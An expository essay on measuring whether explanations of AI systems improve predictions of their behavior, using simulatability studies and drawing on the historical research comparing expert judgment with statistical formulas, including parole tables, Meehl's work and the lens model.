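# Why Added Explanations Often Fail to Improve Predictions of AI Behavior

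## Predicting an AI system with and without an explanation

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why it behaved as it did, and a main reason to want one is to predict what the system will do next. Researchers can test whether explanations help with this by asking a person or another AI model to predict the system's answer to a new question, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanation clearly helps in some of these experiments, but in many others it adds little or nothing, even when it is fluent and sounds right.

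*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like the following. A language model reads about a man in his forties whose chest pain does not look like angina. His resting heart trace, cholesterol, blood pressure and blood sugar are all normal. The model answers that he does not have heart disease. A second man matches the first except that his cholesterol is borderline high and his blood pressure is high. In the simplest version of the task, the two patients differ only in age. The predictor has to forecast the model's answer for the second patient, which may differ from the truth about him and from the answer the predictor would give.

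Even with the model's explanation, a careful reader could still predict either outcome. The model listed five factors as most important: the type of chest pain, the absence of angina during exercise, and normal blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar. Two of these have now changed for the worse, but three have not, and the model attached no numbers to any of them.

A counterfactual test changes an input and checks whether an observer can predict the model's new answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model "simulatable" when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. They ran both a counterfactual test and a "forward" test, in which people study a batch of explained cases and then predict the model's output on unrelated ones. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines the counterfactual task formally. The observer uses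 one input, the model's output and its explanation to form a mental model, a function that assigns to any new input either a prediction or "cannot tell". Hase and Bansal did not allow "cannot tell" because a method could then score well by covering only a few easy cases.

### What the predictor has to go on

A predictor may know the system's base rate, meaning how often it gives a certain answer across a class of cases. This rate can differ from how often the outcome actually occurs. In a breast-cancer version of the task, Mayne and colleagues told predictors that the cancer had returned in 30% of patients. If a model answered "recurrence" for 60% of them, its base rate for that answer would be 60%. For some systems, knowing the base rate is enough to predict nearly every answer. The smallest model in the study, Qwen 3 0.6B, almost always picked the same one of the two possible answers.

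The predictor may also have examples, each pairing a recorded input with what the system did in response. The first heart patient and the model's "no" make one example. Someone with access to a deployed system's logs may have millions.

An explanation is added to these, and the word can mean very different things. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. LIME, a widely used attribution method, gets its scores by running the system on many slightly altered copies of an input and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, put such scores into words using fixed templates such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the top-scoring sentences.

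A self-explanation is a plain-language explanation that the system itself produces, such as the heart-disease assessment. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In one of Hong and Roth's cases, a model was asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. It wrote in its chain of thought that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and it did not give a date.

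Other explanations describe a network's internal parts. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) covers descriptions of single neurons, attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), features that a second network extracts from the first, and whole circuits. For example, researchers have labeled some attention heads as copying earlier words from the same text. Such a label describes a component in general, so the predictor still has to work out what it implies for the patient with high blood pressure, which takes much more work than reading a list of five factors.

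### Measuring the gain

The basic measure is the simulatability gain:

Simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

A predictor who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five points, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the room that was left. They call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

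In their results for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, five language models correctly predicted an average of 72.50% of its answers without its explanations and 82.05% with them, a gain of 9.55 percentage points. Without explanations they missed 27.50%, so the NSG is 9.55 ÷ 27.50, or about 0.35. This means the explanations closed roughly a third of the gap to perfect prediction. An NSG of 1 would mean they closed all of it, and a negative NSG would mean the predictors did better without them.

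Both measures capture only the net change in accuracy. Explanations that correct 15 of every 100 predictions and spoil five produce the same gain as explanations that correct ten and spoil none, though an overseer might view the two very differently. NSG is also unstable when the predictor is already accurate without explanations. An increase in accuracy from 95% to 96% gives an NSG of 20%, and one more percentage point gained by chance would double it.

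### Compared with what?

The 72.50% figure comes from predictors who had already seen one example, the original question and GPT-5.2's answer to it. The same explanations would have produced a different gain over a different "without" condition, and the choice of this condition affects what a result means more than any other choice.

Without a no-explanation condition, a score is hard to interpret. Chen, Zhong and colleagues measured only how well people predicted with the explanation. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had already pointed out two reasons a high score may not reflect a good explanation. The predictor may be able to guess the answer from the input alone, or the explanation may simply restate the answer. The second happens easily. For example, LIME's standard output includes the system's predicted probability, so a person who sees that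 output for the case they are asked to predict already has the answer.

A predictor can match many of a system's answers from the input alone. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model predictors a description of a classification task and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations. The predictors still matched the system's answers more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The researchers chose test cases so that the system was wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a predictor had to reproduce at least 40% of the system's mistakes. Presumably the same cases are hard for both models.

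Comparing against a bare "no information" condition therefore tends to overstate how much an explanation helps, because whatever the predictor learns from examples is also credited to the explanation. Mayne and colleagues tried this condition as a check on their main results. Qwen 3 0.6B, whose explanations had helped least under the one-example comparison, now showed the largest gain of its family. This was because the model had odd habits and predictors learned a lot from seeing one of its actual answers, not because its explanations had improved.

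Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, built a whole ladder of comparisons. They asked small language models yes-or-no questions about invented scenarios and scored each forecast by its distance from the probability that the model really gave to "yes" (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero is a perfect forecast). These are the scores for one of the models on two of their twelve topics:

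| What the forecast rests on | Hiring decisions | Advanced AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model's average answer (base rate) | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Its answer to the most similar past question | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| A logistic regression fitted to past answers | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 with ten similar questions and answers | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus the model's self-explanations | 0.02 | 0.10 |

For hiring, the ten examples account for the whole reduction in error, and the explanations added nothing. The error in the bottom row is six sevenths lower than the base rate's, but no lower than in the row just above, which has the examples without the explanations. More information of the same kind does not always improve the forecast either. On questions about advanced AI, the single most similar example gave a worse forecast than the plain average.

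The fair row for comparison depends on what the predictor would have had without the explanation. For a system with a long record, the predictor could have had many examples, and an explanation that beats only the base rate is not worth reading. For a new system, or a kind of case that the record does not cover, the predictor may realistically have one example or none. Hase and Bansal used the stricter comparison. Their participants studied 16 examples and made forecasts, then studied the same examples with explanations and made the forecasts again. According to the researchers, no earlier evaluation had included this control.

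The choice of test questions also matters. Mills and colleagues avoided questions with objectively right answers. If a system usually answers calculus problems correctly, they note, a short calculus lesson would help a predictor forecast its answers, although the lesson contains nothing about the system. They also included phrases in the test questions that never appeared in the examples, because a predictor can often handle familiar cases by interpolating between known answers. But counterfactual questions can differ too much from the original. Mayne and colleagues describe a model that explains, by comparing weights, that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and is then asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting its answer requires knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which no explanation of the hummingbird answer would supply. In their own tests,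 the counterfactuals were real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

Finally, the baseline depends on the predictor. Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the five predictors in that study, correctly predicted 65.0% of answers without explanations and 76.9% with them, averaged over all the systems. Gemini 3 Flash, tested on a smaller sample, reached 79.4% without explanations. Replacing the weakest predictor with Gemini 3 Flash therefore raised accuracy more than giving it explanations did.

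### How far a piece of evidence should move a forecast

Medicine has a standard way to express what a single piece of evidence is worth. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, illustrate it with smoking and obstructive airway disease. In the study they use, 28.4% of patients with the disease had smoked heavily (a pack a day for 40 years, or the equivalent), against 1.4% of patients without it. The ratio is about 20.4. To apply it, one turns the starting probability into odds and multiplies. For a patient whose other signs suggest a 10% chance of disease:

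Odds before: 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.11

Odds after: 0.11 × 20.4 = 2.27, which is a probability of 2.27 ÷ 3.27, or 69%

In the same study, 16.9% of patients with the disease had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 to 40 years, compared with 16.7% of patients without it. The likelihood ratio is 1.01, so learning that a patient has this history should leave the estimate at 10%. Evidence with a ratio of one is nondiagnostic, even when, like heavy smoking, it seems to point strongly to disease.

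We can read explanations of AI systems the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model changes its answer on 20% of counterfactual questions. The feature we altered appears in its explanation in 60% of the cases where it changes its answer and 30% of the cases where it does not. The ratio is 2, so when the feature appears, the odds of a change go from 0.25 to 0.5 and the probability rises from 20% to 33%. The predictor has learned something, but the best single guess is still "no change", so the simulatability gain is zero. The ratio would have to exceed 4 to change that guess. A measure that counts right and wrong forecasts can therefore miss modest information, which is an argument for scoring probabilities as Mills and colleagues did. A sensible predictor should also often keep the same answer after reading a modestly informative explanation.

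### Four conditions

For an explanation to improve on what the predictor could do without it, and for anyone to act sensibly on the improved forecast, four things have to hold:

1. The explanation contains information that the predictor lacks.
2. The predictor can extract that information.
3. The predictor gives it the right weight.
4. The predictor knows how far to trust the resulting forecast.

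An employment case from Mayne and colleagues shows how an explanation can add new information about a system. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged that a recently hired woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave most weight to her short tenure, while Claude pointed to low pay in a junior post for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, she has a postgraduate degree and has been with the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 answered that she would stay, and Claude answered that she would leave. The original question and answer gave no way to tell the two models apart, but given each model's own explanation, all five predictors forecast both answers correctly. The calculus lesson, by contrast, is true and relevant to the answer but gives no new information about the system to anyone who knows calculus.

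An explanation can also contain useful information that predictors fail to use. Mayne and colleagues collected chains of thought from the Qwen 3 models that averaged 722 words, while the explanations those models wrote for users averaged 135. Predictors did better with the short explanations. The researchers suggest that length may have made the useful information harder to find, but they note that only the short explanations were written in response to a direct request to name the important factors.

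The difficulty with the second heart patient is weighing the evidence. The predictor has found the relevant lines and knows that two favorable factors are gone, but must still decide whether their absence is enough to change a "no" to a "yes". Predictors can easily give too much weight to a detail whose likelihood ratio is close to one, or let several such details outweigh a good base rate.

Explanations made forecasts of GPT-5.2's behavior more accurate, but about 18% were still wrong. An overseer who knows this can check the doubtful cases or keep a safeguard in place, but one who finds the explanation convincing and trusts every forecast may be worse off than before reading it, despite the gain in accuracy.

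## Expert judgment against statistical formulas: the record since 1928

Long before there were AI systems to forecast, psychologists argued over whether a detailed account of a particular delinquent, student or psychiatric patient improves predictions about that person. In 1942, the personality psychologist Gordon Allport argued that it does. Suppose that 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again. Allport denied that a particular delinquent from a broken home therefore has an 80% chance of doing so. He held that the person is certain to offend again or certain not to, and that an observer who knew all the causes at work in his life could say which. Allport wrote that psychological causation "is always personal and never actuarial", where "actuarial" refers to the way insurers calculate risks from records of past cases.

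Doctors made a similar complaint about medical statistics, and the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered it in 1952. If every patient is unique, Hill wrote, "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical". A doctor who picks a treatment also relies on what happened to earlier patients, even if there were only two or three. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells both arguments and puts the psychologist Paul Meehl somewhere between them, though closer to Hill.

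Allport was right about an observer who knows all the causes, but a parole board has to rely on an expert who knows only some of them. Whether that expert predicts better than a count of similar cases is an empirical question. Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) set out how to test it fairly. The expert and the formula should use the same data, which can be anything from test scores to interview notes. The expert combines the data in their head (clinical judgment), while the formula combines them by a fixed rule derived from past frequencies (statistical prediction). The question should have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole, and the score should be averaged over many cases. Meehl accepted that a clinician who says "this one is different" may be right, but the only way to know how much weight to give such remarks is to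 count how often they have proved correct.

### Burgess's parole table

The earliest study that Meehl found came from Illinois and grew out of a dispute. *Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931) describes the dispute. In 1923 Sam Warner compared 300 men who had succeeded on parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory with 300 who had violated it. He concluded from about sixty items in their records that the parole board had little to base its decisions on. Hornell Hart looked at the same figures and thought the board could halve its violation rate. Many of the differences between the groups were small (4% of the violators and none of the successes reported that their mother had been arrested or jailed), but Hart proposed adding them into a single score.

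The sociologist Ernest Burgess did this in 1928 with the records of 3,000 men from three Illinois prisons. Burgess used 21 factors, including age, type of offense and work record. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, explains the scoring: a man got one point for each factor on which men like him had violated parole less often than average, and every point counted the same. The best-known table covers 1,000 of the men:

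| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

According to Recht, two prison psychiatrists had also judged the men's prospects. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, and their predictions of a violation 30% and 51%. A simple rule that predicts success for anyone with ten or more points was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% when it predicted a violation. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, instead describe three psychiatrists, who were slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts,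 the score gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many undecided.

The score looks much less impressive when compared with the base rate. Of the 1,000 men, 285 violated parole, so predicting success for everybody would have been right 715 times. The ten-point rule is right 722 times. A better cutoff, which predicts a violation only for the 110 men with six points or fewer, is right 757 times and makes about 15% fewer errors than predicting success for everybody. Even that somewhat overstates the table's accuracy, because Burgess built the table from the same men. In 1949 Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan compared 22 published parole tables with the base rate and, as Schuessler reports, found an average reduction in error of 16%.

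So a formula can match or outperform the experts and still predict little better than the base rate alone. But counting right and wrong forecasts understates the table's usefulness. It separates men with a 1.5% risk from men with a 76% risk, which helps a board decide whom to release first or supervise closely.

Knowing the men personally did not help much either. In 1934 Ferris Laune asked several prisoners for their hunches about 150 fellow inmates they knew. By 1950 researchers could compare the hunches with what 110 of these men had done on parole. The hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, and neither was much better than the base rate.

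### Students, patients and the meta-analyses

The formula did better against the experts in two other early studies that Grove and Meehl describe. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted freshman grades from an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counselors had both of these, as well as further test results, a personality inventory, a vocational interest test, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and their own interview with the student. They did about as well as the equation for women but worse for men, for whom the equation explained 8% more of the variation in grades.

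In 1941, Phyllis Wittman studied schizophrenic patients about to receive electroshock therapy. Psychiatric staff met to predict how each patient would respond, while Wittman scored the patient on a 30-item scale. The scale was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission, and the staff for 52%. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right for roughly 81% and the staff for roughly 45%. A staff meeting also judged the outcomes, which should have favored the staff's own predictions.

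Meehl's book covered about 20 such studies, and in essentially all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. The largest collection, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies on subjects as varied as medical diagnosis, parole, job training and business failure. The formula was clearly better in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in just under 6%. (Grove and Meehl had earlier counted 64, 64 and 8 studies in these three categories.) "Clearly better" meant a gap about as large as 60% correct against 50%. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

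Most of these studies broke Meehl's rule about equal data by giving the experts everything the formula had and more. In none did the formula have more. The eight studies in which the experts did better had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and the experts' extra information. That is plausible, but eight studies are too few to rule out some narrow kind of case in which experts really are better.

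Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis in 2006. Of its 48 comparisons, 52% favored the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favored the expert. Overall, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. The two teams presumably drew on many of the same studies, so this is weaker evidence than an independent replication.

Later work in medicine has qualified this finding without reversing it. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mostly to the thresholds they use for calling a patient ill. A method that calls more people ill misses fewer diagnoses but raises more false alarms. Which error is worse depends on the disease, so accuracy alone can't determine which method is better. Recht, looking back over seventy years of studies, still considers the formula's advantage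 about as robust as any finding in social science.

### Objections and replies

Grove and Meehl answer 17 objections that practitioners have raised to this result, including that the experts in the studies were poor or badly trained. Across the 136 studies, neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how experts fared against the formula. In a 1965 study by Lewis Goldberg, judges diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles and learned after each of 861 judgments whether they were right. Even with this feedback, they did much worse than an equation that gave equal weight to four variables. A particular clinician could be an exception, but would need a track record to show it.

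In most of the studies, the experts had richer material than the formulas but did not predict more accurately. This counts against another objection, that formulas use sparse numerical data and miss what an interview or a nurse's notes would reveal. A formula can also use such material if someone codes it, for example by entering a one whenever a nurse describes a patient as "withdrawn", although coding loses some of the detail.

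Allport argued that each case is unique. Grove and Meehl respond by asking the reader to imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose between two revolvers, one with a single live round in its six chambers and the other with five. There is no series of games to average over, yet nobody would say that the choice makes no difference.

A harder version of the objection concerns which base rate to use. Grove and Meehl use Meehl's own risk of dying within a year as the example. An insurer could start from the death rate for white men aged 75. The rate is higher for those with Meehl's damaged heart valve, and lower for those who have the damaged valve but also walk five miles a day. Each rate is correct for its own class of people. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class that still has enough cases for a stable rate, but rates become less stable gradually as classes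 shrink, so there is no obvious place to stop. Grove and Meehl also accept that a rare, decisive fact, such as a broken leg, can justify overriding the formula.

Some practitioners would rather use both methods, and Burgess held a version of this view. Illinois began to give its parole board statistical forecasts in 1933, and Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, warned against using them "too mechanically". The board also had a psychiatrist's report, a criminal history and a hearing with the prisoner. But the two methods can disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. Showing experts the formula's prediction does not seem to solve this. According to *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a notebook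 page last updated in 2025, formulas outperform even experts who have seen the statistical results, apparently because the experts trust their own judgment too much.

Changing conditions are a stronger objection to statistical formulas than Grove and Meehl allow. Schuessler describes a table that Barkev Sanders built from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934. Violation rates rose steadily from the best-scoring group to the worst. When Sanders scored the men released over the next six months in the same way, the rates varied so erratically between groups that the pattern may have been chance. An Illinois table from 1938 predicted too many violations for the men paroled in the following two years. Grove and Meehl recommend periodic checks, and they rightly point out that the same changes will mislead an expert whose intuitions come from past cases. But a formula without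 maintenance can fail quickly, and Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well.

The objection most relevant to explanations is that an assessment is meant to provide understanding rather than prediction. Grove and Meehl call this view immoral because patients and taxpayers are paying for good decisions. They add that understanding beyond the facts already known to predict the outcome does not seem to accomplish much.

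### What the comparisons leave open

The studies support that last claim only indirectly, because they compare ways of combining information. Sarbin's counselors interviewed every student and did no better than an equation that used only the test score and school record. The counselors may have learned nothing more about future grades from the interviews, or they may have learned something useful and given it the wrong weight. Either would explain the result. To tell which, Sarbin could have had the counselors rate each student after the interview, added the rating to the equation and checked whether its forecasts improved. Comparing forecasts of an AI system's behavior with and without an explanation is a test of this kind.

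The record also concerns questions whose possible answers are listed in advance. A formula suits such questions, including whether an AI model will refuse a request. Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Asking what a model might do that we have not thought of is a question of that kind. The studies also score methods by their average performance. Recht argues that this choice nearly guarantees a win for formulas, because a rule built from past frequencies is close to the best one can do on average when the future resembles the past. A person affected by one decision may care about things that the average leaves out.

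The formula's advantage is also often small. Almost half of the 136 studies had no clear winner. Grove and Meehl count ties as wins for the formula because it costs less to use. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. This argument works only where somebody has already recorded enough outcomes to build a formula.

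Experts also supply much of what goes into the formulas. Most of the items on Wittman's scale were clinical judgments, some highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The psychiatrists could evidently observe things that helped to predict recovery, but they were much worse at combining those observations into a prediction.

Parole researchers came close to testing whether a deeper account of a person improves on predictions made from plain facts. In 1942 Richard Jenkins and colleagues scored 221 boys on 95 items, 28 of them personality characteristics. The scores were related to how the boys did on parole, but as Schuessler points out, the researchers never showed that the psychiatric items improved on the objective ones. Daniel Glaser had more success in 1954. He started from the theory that men reoffend because they identify with crime as a way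 of life, and he scored prisoners on seven items that reflected this. The resulting table predicted somewhat better than a twelve-item table that Ohlin had built by testing which of the available facts predicted best. The theory helped because Glaser used it to choose which facts to collect, which he then combined in a table.

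## Why a formula with less information can predict better

Sarbin's counselors had both of the numbers used in the equation. In principle, they could have matched it by using those numbers as it did and ignoring the interview, the questionnaire and the extra tests. They did worse for the male students, so something about how they combined the information must have made their predictions less accurate. Recht attributes results like this to how the studies score predictions. Other researchers have studied how people weigh evidence and how consistently they do it.

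### What scoring by averages rewards

Recht adapts an argument that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. For each of N people, a forecaster sees a fixed set of data x and gives a probability p that some event, such as a parole violation, will happen. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule S(p, y) turns each forecast and outcome into a penalty, and the forecaster's score is the average penalty.

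Start by putting everyone with identical data into one group. The forecaster has no way to tell these people apart, so they must all get the same forecast, p(x). Let n(x) be the size of the group and q(x) the share of its members for whom the event happened. The average penalty is then a weighted sum over the groups:

Average penalty = Σ (n(x) ÷ N) × [ q(x) · S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) · S(p(x), 0) ]

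The forecast for one group doesn't affect the penalty for another, so we can minimize the bracket separately for each group. The only fact about a group's members that appears in the bracket is their outcome rate, q(x). The best forecast therefore depends only on that rate, whatever the scoring rule.

A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (p − y)². With this rule the bracket becomes q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to:

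q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first part. The second part is zero only when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's rate. In Burgess's parole table, 34.1% of the men with ten points violated parole. If the points are all we know, forecasting 34.1% for each of them gives an average penalty of 0.225. A forecast of 50% gives 0.250, and a forecast of 10% gives 0.283.

Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that once everyone agrees on the metric, it determines the best procedure. Recht concludes that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition".

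The algebra is right, but it proves less than that, because q(x) in the derivation is the rate among the people whose outcomes we are forecasting, and nobody knows it until the outcomes are in. In practice, a formula has to use the rate among earlier people and assume, as Recht accepts, that it also holds for the new ones, but the rates in Sanders's table of federal prisoners did not hold.

A real formula also needs enough cases in each group. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow about two million combinations, and he had the records of 3,000 men, so nearly all the groups would have been empty. Rates from small groups are also unreliable. If the true rate is 34%, a rate calculated from 88 men will typically miss it by about five percentage points, and a rate calculated from five men by about 21. An expert whose forecasts were typically off by 15 points would beat the five-man table. Burgess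 avoided the problem by adding the factors into one score. That was sensible, but it assumes that every factor counts equally, which Wald's argument doesn't justify.

The derivation also compares only forecasters who have the same data, but in most of the studies the experts had more than the formula did. Extra data split the groups more finely, so the best possible predictions are, on average, at least as good as before. By this argument, Sarbin's counselors should have been able to match or beat the equation. Explaining why they didn't requires knowing how people use the information they have.

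### The lens model

Psychologists have studied this with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. In this model, a judge cannot see the outcome directly and infers it from a set of cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the model with a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from the biopsy slides of 193 patients. The cues were nine features of the slides, and the outcome was how many months each patient lived.

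The lens model equation splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

Achievement = knowledge × predictability × consistency + residual term

In the usual symbols, this is r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²). Each quantity is a correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

- Achievement (r) is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Predictability (Rₑ) measures how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes.
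- Consistency (Rₛ) measures how closely a weighted sum of the cues, fitted to the judge's own judgments, follows those judgments.
- Knowledge (G) is the correlation between these two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the right relative weights.
- The residual term is positive when the judge picks up something real that the sums miss, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact that the researchers did not record. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained.

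Suppose, with invented numbers, that a counselor knows exactly how much weight to give test scores and school records, and that the weighted combination correlates 0.60 with college grades. If the counselor's ratings follow that combination perfectly, achievement is 1 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.60. Now suppose that half of the variation in the ratings comes from the counselor's mood and the impression each student made in the interview, neither of which is related to grades. Consistency falls to √0.5, or about 0.71, and achievement falls to 0.42, even though the counselor still knows the right weights. An equation that used only the test scores and school records would stay at 0.60.

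In this example, a useless interview does the same damage as a changeable mood because it moves the ratings for reasons unrelated to the outcome. This is true even if it doesn't push them in any particular direction.

### Models of the clinicians

If inconsistency lowers accuracy, a copy of the judge that applies the judge's weights consistently should predict better than the judge. Goldberg tested this in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), using data that Meehl had collected. Each of 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on each patient's profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The patients' clinics had diagnosed each one as psychotic or neurotic.

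For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings. This step did not use the true diagnoses. Goldberg then checked both the psychologists and their models against the diagnoses, and 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. Even when Goldberg built the models from about 86 profiles and tested them on the other 775, the models were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. The result is more surprising because clinicians at the time believed that patterns among the scales distinguished the two groups of patients, and a weighted sum cannot represent such patterns.

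The gain was small, however. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Goldberg's averages roughly account for these figures. The best weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.46 with the diagnoses. Multiplying that by the psychologists' knowledge (0.68) gives 0.31, and multiplying again by their consistency (0.77) gives 0.24. The residual term adds almost 0.05. So the psychologists noticed something useful that the weighted sums missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than this raised it.

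Wrong weights reduced the psychologists' accuracy about twice as much as inconsistency did. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, reanalyzed the same data and found that their pooled judgment gave the scales associated with psychosis 5.4 times the weight of those associated with neurosis, while the ratio in a model of the actual diagnoses was 1.3. Six of the 29 psychologists treated high scores on the neurosis scales as a sign of psychosis, when they were evidence against it.

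A model of a judge reproduces that judge's mistaken weights. Averaging across judges worked slightly better. The mean of all 29 ratings for each patient correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. Replacing these averages with a model of them did not improve the correlation, presumably because averaging had already canceled most of the random variation. Averaging could not cancel a mistake that most of the psychologists shared. A formula that only added and subtracted a few of the scores reached 0.44, higher than the best individual psychologist at 0.39.

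### Equal and random weights

Goldberg thought that the models worked because they captured each judge's policy and removed the noise. In 1979 Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described a harder test of this idea. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had taken the cues from five studies and put them on a common scale. They set the direction of each cue by common sense (higher test scores predict higher grades) and drew the size of its weight at random. They did this 10,000 times for each study, and also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlations with the true outcomes:

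| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
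| Values of ellipses (laboratory task) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges. The judges' weights therefore seem to have added little beyond the direction of each cue, and most of the models' advantage came from applying some reasonable rule every time. In the ellipse task, simple addition still reached 0.97, even though the experimenters had built the task on a formula that multiplies the cues together.

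Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rise and fall together. If two cues X and Y are unrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate 0.80. Weights fitted to past cases also reflect chance patterns in those cases. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per cue to predict better than equal ones. Equal weights predicted better in the grade studies, which had 90 students and ten cues, or nine students per cue.

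Fitted weights predicted much better in the psychosis data. With 78 patients per cue, the weights were stable. Dawes also notes that the result about similar sums holds only if the cues are not negatively related once they are all scored in the same direction. Ganzach found that neurotic and psychotic scores tended to rise together in these patients, although they pointed to opposite diagnoses. That is probably why the balance between them mattered so much.

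Dawes knew of only one published study in which models of judges failed to beat the judges themselves. In 1976 Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms, half of which had gone bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 44.4 firms correctly on average, and the models of their judgments 43.3. After Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed ratios, 72% of the models beat their officers. But a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 48 firms correctly. Choosing the best ratio is easier once the outcomes are known, but the officers had that ratio and four others, and only nine of the 43 did better than it did alone.

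Einhorn's pathologists, like the psychiatrists in Wittman's study, were better at observing than at combining what they observed. Their overall ratings of severity were practically unrelated to survival. But Dawes reports that the slide features they had coded did predict survival once a regression combined them.

### What the larger collections found

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathered lens-model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. Achievement averaged 0.55, knowledge 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80. Models of the judges would have averaged 0.64 for achievement. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

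These averages probably overstate how well people judge in practice. About four fifths of the tasks were laboratory exercises, most of them with only two or three cues. Knowledge averaged 0.71 on tasks with more than three cues and 0.88 on the simpler ones. Once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between tasks, experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate.

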